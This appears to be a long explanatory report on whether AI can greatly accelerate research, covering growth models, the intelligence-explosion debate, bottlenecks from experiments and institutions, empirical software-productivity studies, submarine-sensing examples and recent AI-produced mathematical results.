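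They had in mind systems such as Atomwise's, which predicts which molecules might make good drugs. A chemist who uses it still has to choose the disease, make the compound and decide what the results mean. Calling AI a meta-technology means expecting it to be useful across the economy, as electricity is, to change how people invent, as hybrid corn did, and also to do much of the inventing itself.

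### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^φ

- A is the level of technology, usually measured by how much an economy can produce from a given amount of labour and equipment. dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- L is research effort, which is roughly the number of researchers, adjusted for how good they are.
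- θ (theta) is a constant for how productive research is in general.
- λ (lambda) allows for crowding. If it is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If it is lower, they get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If it is positive, old discoveries help researchers make new ones. If it is negative, researchers have already made the easy discoveries and the remaining ones take more work.

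Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, θ × L^λ × A^(φ−1). If φ is 1, the last term equals 1, and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If φ is less than 1, the same researchers produce a smaller percentage gain each year, so the world has to keep adding researchers to maintain the growth rate.

The evidence suggests that φ is well below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and other economists that the world's research effort rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant.

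Suppose AI suddenly raises research effort tenfold, and effort then keeps growing at about its usual 4% a year. Progress immediately becomes ten times faster if λ is 1, but only about three times faster if λ is 0.5, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

The gain then fades. Bloom and his colleagues' figures imply a φ of about −2.1 if λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, the same history implies a φ of about −0.55, since crowding then accounts for more of the slowdown and harder ideas for less of it. With these values, technology would grow each year as follows:

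| Time since research effort rose tenfold | Growth if λ = 1 | Growth if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Immediately after | 12.9% | 4.1% |
| 10 years | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 20 years | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 50 years | 1.5% | 1.7% |

In the first ten years, the world would make about 44 years' worth of ordinary progress if λ is 1, and about 27 years' worth if λ is 0.5. In both cases, the sudden rise in research effort eventually puts technology just under 60 years ahead of schedule and no further, because effort growing at 4% a year would have risen tenfold in that time anyway. Keeping progress at ten times its normal pace requires research effort to keep growing much faster than 4% a year.

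### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who work at the research group Forethought, think AI can supply this growth. They expect that once AI can do the work of human researchers, the world will probably make a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the years after 1925 passing ten times as fast. In that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

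They first calculate how much research effort this would take. They set λ at 0.75 and φ at −1.4, so they already assume that ideas keep getting harder to find.

1. To make progress ten times faster, research effort first has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. To keep progress at that speed, effort then has to grow ten times as fast as usual, by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years that is another factor of about 29.
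3. Multiplying the two gives about 620.

A more exact calculation gives a doubling every year, or roughly a thousandfold increase over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse then multiply by ten, because thinking alone cannot replace laboratory equipment and experiments. They conclude that research effort would have to rise 10,000-fold.

Next they estimate how fast AI's research effort would grow after AI reached parity with human researchers, meaning that it contributed as much to research as all of them together. They think AI will probably reach parity within two decades, and perhaps within one. AI's research effort grows when developers use more compute for training, find more efficient methods, or get more chips to run copies of their models.

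| | Growth per year in early 2025 | After parity, conservative case | After parity, aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5 times | None | 2 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Compute for running models | 2.5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | At least 25 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| Total growth over ten years | – | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

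AI research effort, growing 25-fold a year, doubles about every 11 weeks, while human research effort, growing 4% a year, takes about 18 years to double. Even the conservative case produces a thousand times as much growth as MacAskill and Moorhouse think is necessary, and they calculate that it would bring more than 300 years of progress in a decade.

These totals assume that a tenfold gain in effective training compute lets a developer run ten times as many copies of an equally good model. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a weaker link, in which halving the cost of running a model takes four times as much effective training compute. On that assumption, growth in the conservative case falls from 5 times a year to about 3.2 times, and the total over ten years falls from 10 million to 100,000. That is still ten times what their argument needs.

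Crowding is a more serious problem for the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that λ, the parameter for crowding, is hard to estimate for a whole economy. They assume a value of 0.75, taken from Bloom and his colleagues, and apply it to a ten-millionfold rise in research effort. Nobody knows whether the ten-millionth copy of an AI researcher would find anything useful to do. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an equation in which extra researchers help less and less as their number grows. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that under this equation, it is no longer clear that AI would bring a century of progress in a decade.

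The conclusion is also about average progress across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, to speed up less. They point out that the world could make a century's worth of progress overall even if medicine made none. If they are right, AI would transform technology as a whole, but governments couldn't assume that it would transform the particular fields they cared about.

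### AI that improves AI

The aggressive case, unlike the conservative one, depends on AI speeding up AI research. That idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In 1965 Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

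The research equation can describe this loop if A stands for the efficiency of AI software instead of the technology of the whole economy. The amount of research that AI can do is then the available compute, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = θ × C^λ × A^(λ+φ)

The percentage growth rate keeps rising if λ + φ is greater than 1, because better AI speeds up research more than ideas getting harder to find slows it down. The growth rate falls if the sum is less than 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures for the whole economy give 0.75 − 1.4, or −0.65, which is far below the threshold for explosive growth.

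Software might be different, because it may still have plenty of easy improvements left. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several areas of software in which doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance or efficiency. They think the odds that AI could keep speeding up its own improvement in this way are roughly even. Their example of a loop that did not sustain itself is the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which must have saved time for the engineers who designed the next photocopier but did not lead to explosive progress in the technology.

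#### How quickly the loop can turn

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this equation leaves out an important delay by treating improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI has to design a better system, and someone has to train it, before that system can start on the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

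In the equation, if λ + φ is greater than 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date. Nobody expects this to happen, but many researchers have used the model to describe the years leading up to such a date. Ord proves that when improvement comes in separate steps, A can become infinite by a given date only if the time each step takes (the generation time) shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the improvement at each step.

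An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the difference. Suppose AI takes two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers let it make the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on. However many doublings there are, they all fit into four years. But suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The first five then take almost 47 months and make computers 32 times faster. After that, speed doubles every month and never becomes infinite.

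Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a much faster rate, and finally level off. Even in the example with a one-month minimum, computers become about 4,000 times faster every year.

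He also warns that A in these models usually measures efficiency, not intelligence. Even unlimited efficiency might not make a model good at work that a computer cannot check, which could include designing a submarine sensor.

In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but that AI research could be dangerous without one. If AI made that research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get ten years' worth of progress every year.

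*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers assessed a similar argument, that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research and development. The median respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 41–60%, much as in earlier surveys since 2016. The survey was done before reasoning models existed, and AI researchers are not necessarily experts in how other sciences advance.

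### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that belief in an intelligence explosion rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against the very strong claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often stops, and he gives the example of a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026.

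One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold, so they needed far more people and money. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. An AI might do research faster than a person, but the remaining ideas would still be harder to find.

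This is a good argument against assuming that growth will happen automatically. It is weaker against MacAskill and Moorhouse, who include the effect in their equation and still reach their conclusion. To refute that conclusion, a critic would have to show that ideas get harder to find faster than they assume, or that AI research effort will grow much more slowly than they assume.

Thorstad also argues that enormous increases in computing have produced only modest increases in ability. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has come with only linear growth in Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

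The strength of this objection depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, a player's odds of winning. If a chess program's rating rises by the same amount each year, its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by a constant factor. The same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other, and neither scale is obviously the right one. For the effect on technology, how much research a machine can do is a more useful question than how intelligent it is.

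Thorstad also objects that one slow step can hold up everything else. If a computer program spends a tenth of its time on steps that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times faster. Thorstad applies this to AI's improvement of itself, where the slow steps might include mining materials or building chip factories. The same limit applies to other research. If a tenth of the time in a drug project is spent waiting for patients to respond, using AI to speed up the rest can't make the project more than ten times faster.

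Thorstad's arguments are therefore strongest against an intelligence explosion that continues until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. A tenfold speed-up in other technologies requires much less. Millions of copies of a machine about as good as a skilled researcher might be enough. He separates the explosion from weaker claims about economic growth, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

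### Submarines in 2040

Pruet and colleagues use submarines to show what a speed-up could mean for national security. The United States, Britain, France and Russia keep nuclear missiles on submarines because an enemy that cannot find a submarine cannot destroy it in a surprise attack. Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040, sensing would have reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires.

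The example has some basis in current research. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting detectors can pick up very small disturbances. Today's superconductors must be kept extremely cold, which makes these detectors hard to use at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, although Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough as of February 2026. Others are using AI to separate a submarine's magnetic signal from background noise and to combine readings from different kinds of sensors.

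But Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold speed-up rather than forecast it. They say nobody yet has a sound way to predict how much AI will accelerate science, and they quote two very different expectations. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might slow science down if better predictions from a wrong theory lead researchers to keep the theory longer.

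Under the research equation, if undersea sensing behaves like the economy as a whole, ten times the research effort would produce at most about 44 years' worth of progress between 2030 and 2040. The full century's worth in the example would require effort to grow roughly a thousandfold, even without allowing for experiments at sea. But very few of the world's roughly ten million researchers work on finding submarines, so a government with enough chips could multiply the effort in that field a thousandfold long before AI matched human researchers in every field. For a state that wants a particular military advantage, this may matter more than whether AI speeds up all technologies at once.

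### Is AI unique in this respect?

Several earlier inventions also sped up research in many fields, in different ways that correspond roughly to different parts of the research equation.

| Technology | What it does for research | Main effect in the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Preserves discoveries so that strangers can build on them | Raises φ |
| Scientific method | Helps researchers find out sooner which ideas are wrong | Raises θ |
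| Electricity | Powers instruments, lighting and laboratories | Raises θ |
| Computers | Calculate, store data and run simulations | Raise θ, and do some work that people used to do |
| Nuclear fission | Supplies radioactive tracers and beams of neutrons | Raises θ in some fields |
| AI, if the claim is right | Carries out research | Raises L |

Fission is the weakest rival to AI as a technology that speeds up others, since its tools helped only some fields. Writing and the scientific method are much stronger rivals, and probably did more for invention than AI has done so far. Computers come closest to AI because they are useful in nearly every field, engineers use them to design better computers, and they took over some research work completely. At Los Alamos, people used desk calculators to work out how an implosion would behave until punched-card machines took over much of the arithmetic.

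For AI to be unique, four things would have to be true of it that are not all true of any of these:

1. It can carry out a whole research project, including choosing the question and judging the answer. Computers took over the arithmetic at Los Alamos, but physicists still decided what to calculate.
2. Its owner can increase the number of researchers by buying chips. A country that wants more human physicists has to wait about twenty years for them to grow up and qualify, unless it can attract them from abroad.
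3. It moves between fields without much new invention in each one. Electric motors needed engineers to redesign every kind of factory, and a model that needed a similar effort for every science would spread just as slowly.
4. It improves itself enough to keep the process going. The photocopier did not, and computers did so only with the help of a growing number of engineers.

AI already meets the second condition for the tasks it can do. It partly meets the first and third, but less well in fields that depend on physical experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the fourth roughly even odds.

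Even then, population growth would be an earlier example of a similar process. For most of history, better technology allowed the world to feed more people, and more people had more ideas. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. People can carry out whole research projects and move between fields, so this feedback loop had most of the features attributed to AI. The strongest case for calling AI unique is its speed, because a new AI model takes months, whereas each cycle of the earlier loop took a human generation.

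A laboratory that buys more chips without hiring more staff should show whether AI is adding to L or only raising θ. If AI only raises θ, as a better instrument would, the laboratory will soon run out of useful things to do with the extra chips. If AI adds to L by doing the research itself, discoveries will keep increasing as the laboratory buys more chips.

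## What slows the acceleration down

By early May 1945, Los Alamos had the Hiroshima bomb ready except for its uranium, which Oak Ridge did not finish producing until July. Better physicists would have made no difference by then, because they would have had to wait for the same plants. Many doubts about AI as a meta-technology concern delays of this kind, which are the slow steps in Thorstad's objection. However fast the AI thinks, a project may have to wait for a furnace to cool or a ship to become available.

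### The bottleneck formula

Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on work AI can speed up, and let s be how many times faster AI makes that work. If the project used to take one unit of time, the slow part still takes 1 − p, and the rest now takes p/s. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose reading, calculating and writing code take up 80% of a project's time, so p is 0.8. If AI does this work ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its old time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI does it instantly, the other 20% still takes as long as before, so the project can be at most five times faster.

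| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | If AI is 100 times faster | If AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The research equation has no such ceiling, since in it more research effort always brings more progress.

In biomedical research, even a small share of work that AI can't speed up can greatly limit the overall gain. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, 2025) reviewed published speed-ups and concluded that the AI of the time could roughly double the pace of research. They thought future AI might do the mental work up to 100 times faster and the laboratory work up to 25 times faster. At those maximum speeds, a project that divides its time equally between the two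 would run 40 times faster. If 5% of the project's original time is spent waiting for cells or animals to grow, and that can't be shortened, the figure drops to about 14.

Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper about running one program on many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents. The paper also gives a counterpoint, Gustafson's law: people with more processors can take on more problems in the same time, instead of finishing one sooner. A research field can do this too. If every drug needs a five-year trial, AI cannot deliver the first one in less than five years, but it might supply enough candidates for ten trials at once.

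The formula also assumes that the people and money AI frees do not move to the slow steps. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that spends a fixed budget wherever it does the most good. If AI does 80% of the laboratory's tasks for nothing, the laboratory can spend five times as much on each of the others. If the tasks also depend on each other as they do in the bottleneck formula, progress is 25 times faster under his equation, instead of five times. Extra spending can speed up a step that more staff can finish sooner, such as inspecting samples by hand, but not a test of whether a casing survives two years in seawater.

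### From an idea to a working weapon

The magnetic submarine detector from the previous section would have to go through at least seven steps before a navy could use it. The times in this table are invented for illustration, and real programmes vary widely.

| Step | Assumed time | What AI can shorten | What it cannot yet shorten much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1 year | Reading, calculating, proposing new superconductors | Little |
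| Simulation | 1 year | Writing the code, approximating slow calculations | Checking the results against a real sea |
| Physical experiments | 3 years | Choosing which materials to make | Making, cooling and measuring them |
| Testing at sea | 2 years | Planning trials, analysing recordings | Getting ships and a target submarine, waiting for other seasons |
| Factory construction | 2 years | Layout and scheduling | Building work, delivery of special machines |
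| Procurement | 2 years | Drafting and checking documents | Budget votes, negotiations, disputes between bidders |
| Training of users | 1 year | Practice on simulators | Crews' time at sea, working out new tactics |

The whole process takes 12 years. If AI makes theory and simulation ten times faster, it takes 10.2 years, a speed-up of less than 1.2 times. Even if AI finishes all three scientific steps instantly, seven years remain. Procurement is slow partly by design, because legislators want to control the money. The American armed services start planning a budget about two years before they can spend it, so an unexpected discovery often has to wait for the next budget round.

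Some of these steps can overlap, but overlapping them risks money. General Groves began work on Hanford's first full-size reactor before the small pilot reactor at Oak Ridge had started up. If the pilot had failed, he would have wasted a great deal of money.

A long delay, unlike a slow rate of progress, postpones the gains from faster science without making them smaller. Suppose the science of undersea sensing becomes ten times faster in 2030, but a new detector still takes seven years to go from finished science to the fleet. A detector that enters service in 2040 would then use the science of 2033, which would include 30 years' worth of ordinary progress since 2030. Without AI, it would include only three. The delay still leaves planners with an awkward choice between accepting a detector that will be far out of date when it arrives and having none while they wait for a better one. Pruet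 and colleagues say that armed forces have "no structures, organizational culture, or experience" to prepare them for such a pace.

This applies more to some weapons than others. Better software for detecting submarines in recordings from existing sensors needs no factory and little new equipment, so it could reach the fleet much sooner than a new sensor.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists have a version of the bottleneck argument for whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that the scarcest ones limit the total. They call these weak links. (This Jones is Charles Jones, whose earlier work led to the research equation.)

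The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, it can't at all, just as extra left shoes can't make up for missing right ones. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of one task is enough to make total output unlimited. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share q of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by:

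(1/(1 − q))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and the result is the same as the bottleneck formula gives for an instant AI.

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is lower. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI takes over tasks that make up more than half of paid work and a third of GDP. The gain in this case depends heavily on σ. GDP would rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value they use in their main simulations, but it would rise by half if σ is 0.5 and more than triple if σ is 0.75.

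These calculations leave out the workers whom AI replaces. In practice, many of them would move to the tasks that still need people, which would raise output further. As in Benjamin Jones's laboratory, the size of that gain depends on how much adding people to those tasks helps.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth as AI gradually takes over tasks in both research and production. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but the timing is still informative. Growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear, which takes decades even in the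 fast case.

The simulations rest on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". They also take their rates of improvement from the past, and AI may take over new tasks faster than earlier machines did. That could matter a lot, because they estimate that 87% of the productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was that year. Someone who expects AI to transform every field therefore has to argue that it will soon do the remaining tasks, and a model that gets even better at mathematics is weak evidence for that.

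Weak links may slow the benefits of AI more than the dangers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman only at software could do little for the whole economy but could help a criminal hack the financial system. The same may be true between states, because fewer steps have to go well to attack a rival's power grid than to build a new submarine.

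### What happened when programmers got faster

Software is a good place to look for weak links because AI is further ahead there than in most other fields, and developers' tools record each stage of the work.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier and compared their later activity. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone on assigned tasks brought it to 180%.

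The gain shrank at each later stage. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions for users). The bottleneck formula would turn a 17-fold gain in code into a 1.3-fold gain in releases if writing code had been about a quarter of the work. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, close to the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

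They also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. One release can now contain more than it used to, so counting releases may miss some of the gain, and the data leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves. Even so, a fall from 17 times to 1.3 times is too large for counting problems alone to explain.

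*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a single company more closely. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the program. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

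The company reached its goal in the tenth month, when the average active developer was making 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and grew with further use, to about 1.5 times the old level. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at once, so AI may or may not have caused it. Pull requests also got larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces, and few worked much longer hours.

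Code review became the bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so it gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that developers later had to undo did not rise, though He et al. warn that this measure would miss many defects, including code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

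Demirer and colleagues' results support the weak-link argument, but this company's experience also supports the reply to it, because when reviewers could not keep up, the company automated part of their work within months. The company was a favourable case because it set no limit on spending for AI tools and many of its programs were recently written. The gain in its older programs was about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

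### Hospitals, navies and other institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions are the main reason AI will change the world slowly. Where mistakes can kill, they say, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Hospitals have good reason to be slow, as one of the paper's examples shows. American hospitals bought a tool to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tried it on hospital records.

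Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this view more specific in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations set. They disagree both with AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with people who treat today's rules and professions as fixed. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by simulating some of them or by changing how regulators work.

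They also doubt that AI can yet do all the thinking. In their tests, frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. Choosing a good research question is open-ended, so it may continue to limit otherwise automated science. But they plan to repeat the tests as models improve, and such results have tended to go out of date quickly.

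Armed forces are large institutions too, and to assimilate AI a navy has to rewrite tactics, retrain crews and decide which officers may act on a machine's advice. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends less on the technology than on how well the military assimilates it. He compared AI to a feast and said that if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". Another of the officials and experts they interviewed said that leaders had enough information about AI but did not believe it in their gut, and several stressed that commanders need to try the technology themselves. These are opinions, but they come from people who have tried to change such organisations.

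The Manhattan Project is evidence that institutions can move much faster when their leaders are afraid. Groves had top priority for materials and did not have to fight for his budget in public. A government that believed a rival was about to find its submarines might suspend its procurement rules too. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is therefore stronger for hospitals in peacetime than for states that expect a war. Fear shortens the physical steps less, as the wait for uranium in 1945 showed.

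### Can AI speed up the slow steps?

Automated laboratories already make some experiments much faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a chemical system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times faster than the estimate for doing them by hand, partly because it handled 16 samples at once. But another system was only 1.7 times faster, making a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120.

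A robotic protein-engineering project took six months, against six to twelve by ordinary methods, and part of that time went on shipping. Its developers thought better planning could cut the time to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. Most of the possible gain would therefore come from improving deliveries and scheduling, which a company can do without any scientific advance. Hebenstreit and colleagues interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments. All eight named the time scientists take to adopt new tools as a critical bottleneck.

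*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that robots in such laboratories also need computers on site, because a safety cut-out may have to act within a thousandth of a second, too quickly to rely on a model in a distant data centre. Chips and electricity are already scarce, which limits how many of these laboratories can run.

General-purpose robots could take over more of the physical work, including building the factories. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to Jones and Tonetti, argues that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main limit on robots, and that better software is already making up for clumsy hands. It predicts that after 2030 the remaining weak links will mostly be things like energy, not human labour. Some work may stay with people, but an industrial or military build-up does not depend on it. This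 is a good answer to Jones and Tonetti, whose list of hard-to-automate tasks includes dementia care, kindergarten teaching and professional sport. The prediction about robots is much less certain, since fitting out a submarine is much harder than folding a shirt in a demonstration.

Simulation can replace some tests. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on supercomputers and smaller experiments to check that its warheads still work. Its scientists can compare their simulations with records of more than a thousand real explosions. But designers of a new kind of detector would have no such records, so they would need many trials at sea before they could trust a simulation enough to skip the rest.

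AI could also look for designs that avoid the slow steps. For example, it might get the same result from thousands of cheap sensors that existing factories can make, instead of one sophisticated detector that needs a new factory. The benefit of avoiding slow steps grows as everything else speeds up. In the project with p at 0.8, the slow fifth takes up 71% of the remaining time once AI has made its share of the work ten times faster. Making AI's share another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8, while halving the slow part instead raises it to 5.6.

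The easiest way to shorten a slow step is to do less of it, as the software company did with human review. That is riskier with weapons. The US Navy hardly ever tested its Mark 14 torpedo with a live warhead before the Second World War, partly to save money. For almost two years after Pearl Harbor, American submarine crews fired torpedoes that ran too deep, exploded early or hit ships without exploding.

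## Which capabilities AI has sped up so far

Pruet and colleagues assumed the tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing for their example. Several other fields now have results to measure, mostly from the second half of 2026. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues judged that AI had not yet changed the foundations of any country's power. They thought that either the models were not capable enough or nobody had found the right way to use so much of their output. A great deal has happened since then, but much of it has been in research, and faster research may not change a country's strategic capabilities.

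### Mathematics and algorithms

The largest gains are in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI published 372 results from a model it had not yet released. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas, called that "one of the biggest days in mathematical history" in *The Mathocalypse*. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that a large family of optimisation problems is hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career working towards this proof.

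Two of the other results concern calculations that computers do all the time. The Fourier transform splits a signal into the frequencies it contains, and MRI scanners, mobile phones, radar and sonar rely on it. The obvious way to compute it for n samples takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n × log n. For a million samples, it takes roughly 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

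OpenAI's October algorithm for the Fourier transform replaced log n in the operation count with log n raised to a power just below 1. The power is only 10⁻¹³ less than 1, according to *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026). For a million samples, this would save about three operations in every ten trillion, which is less than one operation in total. Cook, a consultant in applied mathematics, called the result amazing and "of absolutely no practical value, for now", but thought the improvement might grow.

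The improvement grew within seven weeks. On 24 November OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that, in the standard theoretical model, a fast Fourier transform (FFT) of n samples needs about n times the square root of log n operations. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the method processes many signals together. A fairly simple polynomial predicts the answer in almost every position, and the algorithm repairs the few where it fails. A million samples would take about 4.5 million operations instead of 20 million, making the new method four or five times faster at best. Real programs would gain less, because they spend much of their time moving data, which the theory doesn't count.

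The proof also shows that no algorithm of this type can do better. Even for a billion samples, the largest possible saving is a factor of about five and a half, so faster Fourier transforms will not revolutionize radar signal processing.

The other everyday calculation is the multiplication of very large whole numbers. David Harvey, a mathematician in Sydney, helped to find the previous best method, which also takes about n × log n steps for numbers with n digits. Most experts believed that nobody could beat it. OpenAI's method does, but it only lowers the power of log n from 1 to a decimal that starts with 54 nines. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, nevertheless calls the improvement enormous, because by the standards of the theory it is far larger than everything mathematicians had achieved since 1971. The theory compares methods as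 numbers grow without limit, and the numbers that computers multiply are much too short for the difference to show.

Matrix multiplication better shows how much faster the research itself has become. AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations for two n × n grids, and mathematicians have tried to lower the exponent since 1969. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, list the records. Between 1990 and 2024, people lowered the exponent by about 0.005, to 2.3713. Google DeepMind used AI to lower it slightly further in August 2026, and that record lasted about two months. In November, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, a drop more than twenty times as large as the one people achieved in those 34 years. A computer has checked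 part of the proof, according to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If the rest holds too, the old conjecture that the exponent was 2 is false.

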